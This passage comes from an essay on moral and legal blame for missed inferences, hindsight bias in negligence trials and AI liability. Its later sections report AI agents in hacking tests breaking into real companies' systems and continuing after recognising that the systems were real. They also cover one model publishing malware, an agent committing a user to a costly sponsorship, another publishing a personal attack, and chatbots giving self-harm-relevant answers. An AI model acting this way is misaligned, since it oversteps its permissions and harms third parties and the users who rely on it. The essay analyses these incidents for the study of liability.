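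Alvarez and Littlejohn also discuss a more precise test for when ignorance excuses. On this test, it isn't fair to blame someone for failing to reach a conclusion if good reasoning could not lead them to it from their present beliefs, apparent memories, perceptions and intuitions. They find something like this plausible for factual mistakes. It excuses the surgeon with the false record, who had nothing from which she could have inferred the right blood type. But they think it is too generous as a general rule because it would also excuse moral mistakes. Rosen describes Bill, who was brought up to believe that his own interests outweigh his wife's claim to the truth. He thinks the matter over carefully, by his own standards, and lies to her. Alvarez and Littlejohn reply that failing to see how much her interests matter is already a failure of practical reason, even if he reasons correctly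 from there.

A route from a person's beliefs to a conclusion can't be sufficient for blame, and they don't claim that it is. As the factors of 2^67 − 1 show, a route may exist that hardly anyone could find. Treating a route as necessary for blame also requires an exception for people who should have had more information. Holly Smith's doctor may have had no route from his beliefs to the danger of oxygen, but he can still be to blame for not having read about it. For missed inferences, the test is most useful for ruling out blame when the person lacked the premises and had no reason to look for them.

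### Annie's three dinners

A case that Amaya adapts from a psychological study shows how these accounts differ. Annie invites a friend who has warned her that he is allergic to peanuts. Running late, she fries chicken in leftover peanut oil, and he has an allergic reaction. In one version, she has forgotten the allergy by the time she starts cooking. In another, she remembers it and knows she is using peanut oil, but doesn't connect the two.

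In a third dinner example, invented here, Annie would have to think much more to discover the danger. Neither she nor her friend knows of any allergy, but he has developed a mild rash after three of the eight meals she has cooked for him. She has kept all the recipes. If she spent an evening comparing them, she would find that only those three meals contained sesame and conclude that it was probably the cause. It doesn't occur to her to compare them, and the sesame in the ninth meal makes him seriously ill.

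Suppose that Annie is a competent cook who is fond of her friend, that she has no intellectual vices, and that she did nothing earlier that she knew was wrong. The accounts then give these answers to the question of whether she is to blame:

| Account | Forgot the allergy | Did not connect the oil with the allergy | Did not compare the recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regress argument | No | No | No |
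| Easy access to a belief she had | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Ability she failed to use | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Reasonable expectation and vice | No | No | No |
| Quality of will | No | No | No |
| Route of good reasoning | No excuse | No excuse | No excuse |

The bottom row shows that the existence of a route to a conclusion settles little. The test gives the same answer for a conclusion one step away and for one that takes an evening's work, because it doesn't account for how hard the route is to find or follow.

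On other views, whether Annie is to blame depends on her character. FitzPatrick can blame her for forgetting if she thinks people make too much fuss about allergies and never listens when they mention one. Angela Smith can blame her if she would have remembered her own allergy but not his. Even a devoted friend might not think of the recipes, so that case is different. But if someone watched a guest fall ill repeatedly and never wondered why, that might show she didn't care much.

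The accounts agree more than the disputes between them suggest. On all of them, Annie would be blameless if her roommate had refilled the olive oil bottle with peanut oil and she had no reason to suspect it. She would be blameworthy if she realised that the oil was dangerous and wrong to use, but used it anyway because she was late. None of the accounts treats the harm itself as proof of fault, or implies that she is to blame merely because the recipes contained the answer. Even Zimmerman could blame her if, after the third rash, her friend had asked whether something in her cooking might be the cause, and she had thought that she really ought to check but decided not to bother.

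Whether a kind and competent person deserves any blame for missing something easy remains in dispute. Amaya argues that ordinary people think so. Annie's friend would probably consider the reaction Annie's fault, and Annie would feel guilty and want to make amends. In the study on which the case is based, many people did blame her. But Amaya admits that the study's scenarios left open whether the person knew of the risk, so some participants may have had a reckless Annie in mind. Wanting to make amends is also weak evidence, since people apologise for pure accidents too, such as stepping on someone's foot when a bus lurches.

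Levy and Talbert have suggested that people blame in such cases only because they see a bad outcome and wrongly infer that the person didn't care. Amaya reports decent evidence against this. Participants in one experiment judged behaviour negligent before they knew how it had turned out, and others still blamed a person after learning that the person did care. So the blame doesn't seem to rest entirely on that mistake, although this doesn't show that it is fair.

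### What "could have inferred" means

All accounts that blame Annie for missing the connection assume that she could have made it. Alexander and Ferzan deny that she could have, because of their argument about control, and they invite anyone who disagrees to "try thinking of what you are not thinking of, but should be!"

Clarke says that one way to bring something to mind is to ask yourself whether there is something you should be thinking of. In his example of forgetting to buy milk, he could not have bought it on purpose while unaware of his plan, but he could still have bought it, because he was able to recall the plan and then act on it. Similarly, Annie could not have used the allergy as a reason to avoid the oil while failing to see the connection, but she may have been able to see the connection and then avoid the oil.

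Saying that she was able to see it must mean something like saying that a good tennis player could have returned a serve she missed. With the same skill and information, and in similar conditions, the player usually does. Being able to see it can't mean being able to produce the thought by deciding to, because people can't do that even with thoughts they have every day. Like Hart, Trofimov looks for evidence in how the person manages on other occasions, and she also asks whether anything was impairing them at the time. A surgeon who checked the blood type at every other operation that day could presumably have checked it at this one, unless she was exhausted at the end of a double shift.

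Trofimov suggests a further test. If a colleague asks the surgeon whether she shouldn't check the blood type first, she will say "yes, of course!" This test works for memory but not for inference, because the question supplies the conclusion, as in Bjerring and Skipper's test of competence. A better question for Annie would be whether anything in this meal could hurt her guest, which makes her think about the problem without telling her the answer. If she would then see the trouble with the oil almost at once, she was able to make the inference and missed it only because she hadn't asked herself the question.

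Inferring something unprompted therefore involves two abilities, and a person may be much better at one than the other. Suppose that when Annie cooks for someone with an allergy, she asks herself about the ingredients 90% of the time, and that when she asks, she spots peanut oil 99% of the time. She then makes the connection at about 89% of such dinners. Suppose also that the rashes have only a 5% chance of making her think to compare recipes, and that if she does, she has a 60% chance of finding the pattern. She then has a 3% chance of discovering the problem with sesame. Someone could say that she "could have inferred" both conclusions, but this would be true of the sesame only in a much weaker sense.

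The figures also show that nearly all of Annie's mistakes with peanut oil come from not asking herself the question. This seems to give capacitarians an advantage, because asking oneself a question is an action, while seeing the answer is not. Clarke says raising a question is as much under our control as moving an arm. But a person needs some reason to raise it, and if that reason doesn't come to mind either, Alexander and Ferzan can make the same objection about the failure to think of the reason.

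The objection is harder to answer when nothing in the situation suggests the question than when there is a cue to which someone like Annie normally responds. Nothing prevented Annie from asking countless questions that afternoon, and it would be absurd to blame her for each one she didn't ask. A warning about an allergy is a clear cue for anyone who then plans a meal, and so is a busy street for a man with an armful of slates. Three mild rashes over eight dinners are a much weaker cue. When the cue is clear, it makes sense to say that the person could have asked, because they nearly always do ask in response to it and would not need to think of the question unprompted.

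Alexander and Ferzan can still say that Annie, like Hart's signalman, did not choose to fail. But deliberate wrongdoing also depends on what comes to mind. Someone who lies to a friend, knowing that he shouldn't, might have told the truth if he had pictured her face when she found out, but he could not choose to picture it before the thought occurred to him. If people are not to blame when a better thought does not occur to them, many deliberate wrongs become excusable too. Levy, who is sceptical about moral responsibility in general, might welcome that result, but Alexander and Ferzan cannot, because they want to punish people for the risks they knowingly take.

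The doctor who missed the clot had a clear cue in this sense, because doctors learn to ask about a swollen calf after leg surgery. He seems to deserve some blame for this, though much less than if he had suspected a clot and sent the man home anyway.

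## How judges and jurors decide what should have been obvious

When a court judges the doctor who missed the blood clot, everyone in the courtroom knows there was one. They can search the notes for anything that points to a clot, and they will quickly find the knee operation, the sore calf and the breathlessness. The doctor had to start from the notes and work out the diagnosis. If the notes held twelve facts (an invented number), he could have picked out 220 different sets of three, and nothing marked the set that mattered. The right set is much easier to check than to find, as are the factors of 2^67 − 1.

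Fischhoff reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) that people who know how something turned out think that outcome was more likely all along. They also change their minds about which facts were relevant. Because they mostly don't notice this, they overestimate what they would have known and what other people did know. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes this effect, called hindsight bias, from outcome bias, the tendency to assume that someone who caused an accident must have been careless.

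*Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin on malpractice claims against radiologists. Berlin wrote that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an X-ray and the jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it.

### How doctors miss diagnoses

*Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon, 2005) analysed 100 diagnostic errors, 90 of which had injured a patient, 33 of them fatally. Faults in how the hospital worked contributed to 65 of the errors, and faults in the doctors' thinking to 74. Of the 320 separate faults in thinking, about 3% were gaps in knowledge, 14% were failures to gather the right information, and 83% were failures of synthesis, meaning that the doctor had information but processed it badly. The most common single fault was premature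 closure, in which a doctor settles on one diagnosis and stops considering others, as did the doctor who decided that his patient was anxious.

These figures suggest that doctors who miss a diagnosis usually know enough medicine to make it. But most cases involved several faults, so we can't conclude that 83% of the errors were missed inferences. The researchers also knew that each diagnosis was wrong, which could have made the available facts seem like stronger evidence than they were. And it is easier for a reviewer to find a fact that a doctor wrote down but didn't use than a question that nobody asked, which may leave no trace in the notes.

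### The Duluth drawbridge

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured how much hindsight affects a finding of negligence. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or a loose boat could jam under the bridge and cause a flood. An operator to raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. Under the Hand formula, the city should therefore hire an operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

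Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. Only 6 of 25 (24%) would have hired one. The others heard nearly the same testimony as a trial, after the city had gone without an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Of these, 29 of 51 (57%) found the city liable, although the judge in the recording told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

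Half of the trial group also heard the judge warn that hindsight is always 20/20 and ask them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. The liability rates were nearly equal, with 14 of the 25 who heard the warning finding the city liable, compared with 15 of the 26 who did not. But the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a 20-point drop in the true rate.

The testimony gives the planners some support. The river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the previous 60 years, about 8%, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. A flood of the kind that happened also needed something to block the gap. The planners may still have been too complacent and the jurors right, since Kamin and Rachlinski allow that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised, and five years out of sixty is a small sample. But the figures make it hard to call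 the city's decision careless.

The participants were students deciding alone, and nobody told them that the claimant has to prove the case. But professional judges seem to have the same difficulty. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes a 2016 study by Oeberst and Goeckenjan in which some judges knew about the harm and others didn't. Those who knew thought they would have foreseen it much more clearly than the others actually did, and they were more likely to find negligence.

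### Does an accident show that the risk was high?

It isn't always irrational to raise one's estimate of a risk after an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a juror thinks there is an 80% chance that the yearly risk of a flood is 5%, and a 20% chance that it is 20%. Her overall estimate is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%.

Then the river floods in the first winter. A flood is four times as likely if the higher figure is right, so she should now think the two figures equally probable. Her estimate rises to 12.5%, which is above the 10% line, without any mistake on her part.

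The 12.5% figure is right for deciding whether to hire an operator next winter, but the city didn't have the flood as evidence, so jurors shouldn't use that figure to decide whether it was negligent. They have to use the estimate from before the flood, which they no longer believe. Their task is harder still if they don't know what the city knew, since a flood also makes it somewhat more likely that someone had seen warning signs. Nobes (2023) found that people attribute more negligence when an accident turns out worse, and discusses whether hindsight bias or reasonable updating of this kind explains it better.

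Kneer and Skoczeń tested this in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. In their main story, Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer, houses her fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years ago. This year she thinks it won't flood, so she spends the money for flood barriers on new kitchens. Some participants read that the river stayed low, while others read that a sudden downpour flooded the lodgings and killed a worker and his two children.

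People who read about the deaths gave higher ratings for the likelihood of a flood and for how far Ms Russel should have been aware of a substantial risk. Their negligence ratings were 0.61 standard deviations higher. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who read about the deaths thought her more negligent than about 73% of those who read the harmless ending did. People seemed to blame Ms Russel more mainly because they thought she had more reason to expect a flood, and therefore that she was more negligent. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) had found a similar sequence of effects.

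Kneer and Skoczeń then showed each participant both endings, with a different farmer in each. About four in five now judged the two farmers equally negligent. So most people don't believe the ending should matter to negligence, and they depart from their own standard when they see only one ending. This is good evidence of bias, although a direct comparison may also push people to answer consistently. About half, however, thought the farmers deserved different amounts of punishment even when they saw both endings.

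### When an AI system saw what the radiologist missed

Jurors may take an AI system's detection of a brain bleed as evidence that a radiologist should have spotted it too. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave members of the public a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), just over 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, compared with half when an AI system had also missed the bleed and about 73% when the AI system had flagged it.

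The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The flag is still relevant, because a radiologist who receives a warning has more reason to look again. It is also some evidence that the bleed was visible, though a computer may detect patterns that people can't see.

How much the flag should count depends on how often the system raises false alarms. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 2% of scans show a bleed, and that the system flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Then the chance that a flagged scan really shows a bleed is

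0.02 × 0.90 / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%.

A radiologist who overrules such a system is right nearly three times out of four. But nobody sues over a false alarm that the radiologist correctly ignored, so jurors see only cases in which the system was right. Telling jurors the system's error rates should help correct this. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that doing so in the experiment made them less inclined to find the radiologist liable.

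The radiologist's own procedure also affects how jurors see the miss. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up with 282 participants. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% thought the radiologist was at fault after looking at the scan only once, after the system flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. The participants seem to have taken the second look as a sign of care, although one could argue that missing a bleed twice is worse than missing it once. Their response fits the idea that negligence depends on the precautions a person took and not on whether they found the answer.

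### Giving jurors the odds

Kneer and Skoczeń tried several ways to reduce the influence of the outcome. The figures here are for the strawberry farm and give the difference, in standard deviations, between people's ratings after the harmful ending and after the harmless one.

| What participants saw or did | Probability of a flood | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ending | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
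| Both endings, side by side | Not significant | Small | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Estimated the risk before learning the ending | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read two possible endings, then learned which was real | Not significant | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Learned an expert's estimate of the earlier risk (5%) | 0.10, not significant | 0.28, not significant | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Asking people for an estimate beforehand helped only slightly here, though it worked better in a second story, about a speeding driver. Describing another possible ending helped more. This may have helped where the judge's warning in the drawbridge experiment failed because Kneer and Skoczeń supplied an alternative, whereas the judge only asked people to imagine alternatives. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form that makes jurors write alternatives down.

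Kneer and Skoczeń slightly overstate their results when they conclude that expert evidence works best and cancels out the hindsight bias. With 169 participants, a measured effect of 0.28 on negligence is compatible with either no effect or one nearly as large as the original 0.61. More than half of the participants still put the risk above the 5% the expert had given them. The evidence is better for probability. When Kneer and Skoczeń combined the two stories, the effect on probability was significantly smaller with an expert's figure than without one.

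In a case about a missed inference, jurors need two probabilities. An expert on risk usually supplies only the first, such as how often a patient with a recent knee operation, a swollen calf and sudden breathlessness has a clot. The second is how often a competent doctor with ten minutes and a full waiting room would think of a clot.

### Blind review

One way to test whether a professional should have noticed something is to give the same material to other professionals without telling them what happened. For a missed bleed, this would mean mixing the scan in with ordinary ones and counting how many radiologists report it. Suppose four out of ten miss it. If 90% of competent radiologists would spot the bleed, four or more misses would occur only about 1% of the time, so the true proportion is probably lower than 90%.

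The drawbridge experiment indirectly supports this approach. The students at the planning hearing were in effect a blind panel, and they reached a very different conclusion from the jurors. But reviewers who know they are being tested may look more carefully than they would on a normal working day. To judge a missed inference, they would also need the whole file, including everything irrelevant, because anyone who summarises it as the operation, the calf and the breathlessness has already picked out the relevant facts, which was most of what the doctor had to do.

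The legal scholars David Wexler and Robert Schopp make a more ambitious proposal, which is to split the trial so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careless before they learn what happened. This may be the only way to remove hindsight bias completely, but Kamin and Rachlinski, who discuss the proposal, think it faces enormous practical difficulties. Jurors would also guess that something had gone wrong, since somebody is suing.

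### Custom and the advice of a machine

Judges can also compare the defendant's conduct with the usual practice of the profession, which was fixed before the accident and so can't be influenced by it. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested how much weight people give to custom when an AI system also gives advice. In their scenario, a cancer patient comes to harm after chemotherapy. The system had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

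Among 1,202 American laypeople, the average rating was 5.45 for a doctor who accepted a system's advice to give the standard dose and 4.74 for one who rejected it. When the system recommended a non-standard dose, the ratings were 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, too close to tell apart. On average across these results, giving the standard dose raised the rating by about 0.3 of a point, and following the system raised it by about 0.4. Giving the standard dose had about the same effect among 1,358 German laypeople. Its effect was not statistically significant among 248 German doctors, which matters because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

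So custom gives a doctor some protection, but not much. Because every participant knew that the treatment had harmed the patient, the experiment can't show whether custom makes people less influenced by the outcome. It also concerned a deliberate choice between two doses. Custom may be less useful in judging someone who overlooked a conclusion, because professions more often have customs about which tests to order than about which conclusions to draw.

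### AI models as judges of what is reasonable

If people find it hard to disregard an outcome they already know, one might ask an AI model instead. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 language models with 500 people on 25 questions about reasonable quantities, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half of the people estimated the reasonable amount, and the rest estimated the ideal amount. Each model answered each question 20 times, giving a number without any reasoning.

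Patel and colleagues conclude that the models generally track human judgments. The models' answers differed significantly from people's on 23 of the 25 questions, but usually by moderate amounts. That count may overstate the disagreement, since 20 answers from one model are not as independent as answers from 20 people. The researchers detected no difference on the other two questions, which were how long a building project may reasonably overrun and how many inappropriate comments a colleague may make before someone should report them.

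Their statement that no average was "wildly divergent" is harder to accept. The median person thought the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before removal, while the models' median answer was 90 days. People thought a car manufacturer should spend 15% of its profits on extra safety features, compared with 5% in the models' answers. The models' answers also allowed longer waits before a criminal trial and longer bans on working for a competitor. The researchers see signs that the models favour governments and companies, but they did not choose the questions to test for this. The models' answers were slightly closer to those of men and of white, older and more educated people.

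The models' answers also varied much less than people's, both within each model and between models. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours as the notice a landlord should give, as if the law had set that number. This would matter in a jury room, because twelve copies of one model would mostly give the same answer, whereas twelve people may disagree about what was obvious and have to argue it out.

A model has one advantage over a juror, since a court could give it the doctor's notes with the ending removed and ask what it would conclude. The study doesn't show how well that would work. None of its questions described an accident or asked what somebody should have inferred, and the models all dated from 2024 or 2025. The answer would also show what the model could infer from the notes, which may be more or less than one could expect of a careful doctor.

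## Inferences that AI systems have missed and who answers for them

AI systems miss inferences too. Some chatbots have answered a question literally when the rest of the message suggested that the person asking was in danger. Some AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction, have broken into real companies' computers while following instructions that described the task as a simulation. American and English courts ask what the developer, the business that deployed the system or its user should have foreseen. They can't hold the system itself liable, because the law doesn't recognise it as a person.

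### Chatbots that answered the question and missed the danger

Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, tested how language models reply to messages from imaginary therapy clients. With help from a psychiatrist on the team, they wrote two messages for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessive and compulsive behaviour. In one of the messages about suicide, the client mentions having just lost a job, then asks a factual question whose answer could help someone harm themselves. A reply counted as inappropriate if it supplied the answer.

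GPT-4o and several versions of Llama replied inappropriately at least 20% of the time on average, even with instructions based on clinical guidelines. Sixteen human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time. The models replied appropriately to mania almost every time and to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model replied appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time. Commercial therapy chatbots replied appropriately about half the time, though that figure rests on few answers. Larger models did not do clearly better than smaller ones. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models.

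Some bad replies did not come from a missed inference. When the researchers placed the message about the lost job partway through a real therapy transcript, GPT-4o said it was sorry, recommended a mental health professional, and then answered the question anyway. Something in the conversation had evidently prompted the recommendation, so the failure was in answering the question. In another message, the client says they are dead and wonders why everyone is behaving normally. All of the models invited the client to say more, but none told the client that they were alive. The models could presumably work out that a dead person does not send messages, but they may have been too agreeable to point it out.

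Suppose that one in 200 people who send a message mentioning a lost job and asking an odd question is at risk (an invented figure). A reader would have no reason to know, in the Restatement's sense, that a particular sender is in danger, but reasonable care may still require a precaution. Asking all 200 how they are before answering would take perhaps ten seconds each, or about 33 minutes in total, and might reach the one who needs help. The researchers' standard therefore seems fair, even if the danger was not obvious.

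It is less clear that every chatbot should reply as well as a therapist. In *Dakter*, the Wisconsin case about the truck driver, the court held that people who do skilled work must use the skill of a reasonable member of their occupation. By analogy, a company that markets its chatbot as a therapist invites comparison with one, while a company that sells a general assistant has a better argument for a lower standard. That argument weakens if the company knows that many of its users confide in the assistant.

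### Test agents that reached real organisations

On 30 July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a piece of information the tester has hidden there. The models were told that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests, had left the connection open.

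Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a model had entered real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

Anthropic bases its account of what the models took to be true on the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. Courts usually have less evidence of what a person was thinking, but written reasoning may not fully record what produced the models' behaviour.

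Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models in the July disclosure, could not reach its fictional target. It then found a real company with the same name, took login credentials and got access to a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs in which this happened, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on.

A newer model, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real computers ran it. To publish it, the model had to open accounts on live services. This was so laborious that Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised that the internet was real. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet, but it decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed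 the year as 2026. This was a poor inference, since any model in use should expect to see dates later than its training data. When unknown computers began installing the software, the model treated them as part of the exercise too.

An internal research model searched the internet for alternatives to its intended target and broke into a machine at a third company. It later noticed that the machine belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped.

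The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model accidentally put its target out of reach and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the test gave it no way to leave. It then attacked an outsider's machine and viewed one person's private information. It mentioned the possibility that the machine belonged to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning blocks.

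Google confirmed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies in May, also during tests by Irregular. One company had the same name as a fictional company in the test (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*). Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that the model had mistaken the sites for part of the test (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). She also said that it stopped in all three cases. According to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, it stopped once it had identified the companies as real.

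| Model | Sign that the target was real | Did its reasoning conclude that it was real? | Did it carry on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | A real person's private information | It hardly considered an unrelated owner | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target was out of reach, but a company with its name was on the internet | Yes, in all four runs | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The work needed to open accounts; unknown computers installing its software | It considered this and rejected it | Yes |
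| Anthropic's internal model | An account unrelated to the exercise | Yes, after breaking in | No |
| Gemini | Not reported | Yes, after breaking in | No |

The last two models show that drawing the right conclusion late still limits the damage. But the incidents were not a controlled comparison, as Anthropic points out, and the models faced different tests with different clues. The clues were also weaker than they look now. Designers deliberately make these exercises realistic, so a company's realistic details were not clear evidence that it was real.

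### Knowing that a target is real and knowing that it is off limits

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, but that recognition was not enough for it to know that the attack was wrong. Security professionals routinely attack real systems with the owner's permission, so the model also needed to conclude that this owner had not agreed to the attack.

Anthropic's account is not quite consistent about why the model kept going after it recognised a real system. According to one passage, the model assumed in two of the four runs that the real company was part of the exercise. According to another, this assumption was the reason in every run where the model recognised a real system and continued. If the first passage is right, the other two runs look like knowing conduct. If the second is right, the model made a bad inference about permission, because its instructions said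 it could not reach the internet, and people who believe an attack is impossible would have no reason to arrange a real company's consent to it.

Mythos 5's conduct is closer to recklessness, as the Model Penal Code defines it, because the model identified the risk and then reasoned that it could dismiss it. A person who reasoned sincerely but badly might be only negligent, so the classification depends on whether the reasoning was an honest attempt to assess the risk or an excuse to continue. Anthropic blamed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" in its September assessment, according to SC Media.

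A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, provides better evidence of knowing conduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In its reasoning, the model judged that GitHub was probably real, but it apparently still treated the project's developers as part of the scenario, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

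Investigators later told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, so it no longer had to infer this. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often acknowledged that it might cause harm and went ahead. Anthropic also restarted several models from the same point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, so the situation did not make the attack inevitable.

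None of this makes the model liable, but it matters for Anthropic, because a developer that has seen a model ignore such warnings will find it hard to argue that the next such failure was unforeseeable.

### Limits that nobody stated

Anthropic had not told its models which systems were in scope, and thinks a prompt explaining this would probably have kept them off the internet. Ordinary users also leave limits unstated because they expect a helper to infer them. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He told the organisers he couldn't pay, and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

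Any human assistant would have inferred that a request for meetings was not permission to spend $31,000. The inference takes one step, and the agent could have checked it by sending one message. The user could also have set a spending limit in a few words. Whether he was careless in not doing so depends on what he had reason to expect. A first-time user may reasonably expect such an agent to ask before it spends anything, but a user whose agent has already made an unwanted purchase may not.

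Yao discusses another case in which the risk was more obvious. A coding agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Its operator had given it broad freedom to submit code, respond to others and write a blog, and had not read the post before it appeared. Even without foreseeing this particular attack, the operator could have seen that an unsupervised agent with a blog might publish something harmful about somebody.

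### Suing the people behind the system

Yao notes that a California statute, AB 316, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself just by arguing that the system acted autonomously. But the claimant still has to prove fault and causation, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

If one of the organisations in the Claude incidents sued Anthropic and Irregular for negligence in an American court, the obvious allegation would be that someone should have checked the connection. Only six of 141,006 runs (about one in 23,500) led to an intrusion, but a developer that tests on this scale has to consider the risk of the whole programme, and one check may cover thousands of runs. With invented figures of $20,000 for the check and $150,000 for the damage from the intrusions, the Hand formula would require the check if the chance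 of such intrusions had been above about 13% beforehand. Jurors who know that the intrusions happened will find it easy to believe that the chance was that high.

The defendants could reply that other developers used the same firm's tests and had the same problem. But a common mistake can still be unreasonable, as Judge Hand said of the tugs without radios. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The claimant faces a more serious obstacle, which is that American courts often refuse damages in negligence for purely financial losses.

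Criminal charges look less likely. The main American statute on unauthorised access requires intent, and no employee appears to have intended these intrusions. Prosecutors in the United States and England also have discretion, so Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of a security company, overstated their duty in telling SC Media that prosecutors must investigate once a victim complains and must indict if an offence is plausible.

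### *Garcia* and *Raine*

Two American lawsuits about chatbots have come closer to testing what a developer should foresee. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the app's makers and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to companion characters on Character.AI, took his own life in 2024. She claimed that the app was defective and that its makers had been negligent. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

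Florida courts generally find a duty of care where the defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk, so Garcia did not need to show that anyone had predicted these particular conversations. But the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what the company should have foreseen or whether the chatbot had missed signs that a careful person would have noticed.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, aged 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts over several months before he took his own life that April. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but the conversations continued. In November 2025 OpenAI denied that it had caused his death, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT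 had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. No court had ruled on the allegations by the end of that year.

If both accounts of the messages are right, the system in *Raine* detected the danger, since it flagged the user's messages hundreds of times and kept suggesting that he seek help. The complaint would then be mainly about what the system did next, as with GPT-4o's reply to the client who had lost a job, rather than about a missed inference.

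Perhaps no employee saw the flags, and an American court might hesitate to treat a stored score as something OpenAI knew. But the parents don't need to prove that OpenAI knew in a negligence claim. They can argue that a reasonable company which built a detector for this danger would have made sure the results reached someone, or at least changed how the chatbot behaved. Blue Bell's shareholders made a similar argument about warnings that never reached the board. OpenAI could answer that detectors raise many false alarms, but that is a weaker reason for ignoring 377 flags from the same person than for ignoring a single flag.

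### How specific foresight has to be

A developer can almost always say truthfully that it did not foresee the exact chain of events. A court that describes the harm in detail would therefore find nearly every failure of an AI system unforeseeable, but it could find nearly all of them foreseeable by describing the harm broadly enough.

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues that American courts should describe the foreseeable harm broadly when they decide whether an AI agent's developer owed a duty of care. The proposal covers personal injury by agents that work with little or no human oversight. One of Abungu's examples is a home agent that turns on the stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire. Courts would treat it as foreseeable that such agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. They would still examine the particular facts to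 decide whether the developer was careless and whether that carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury.

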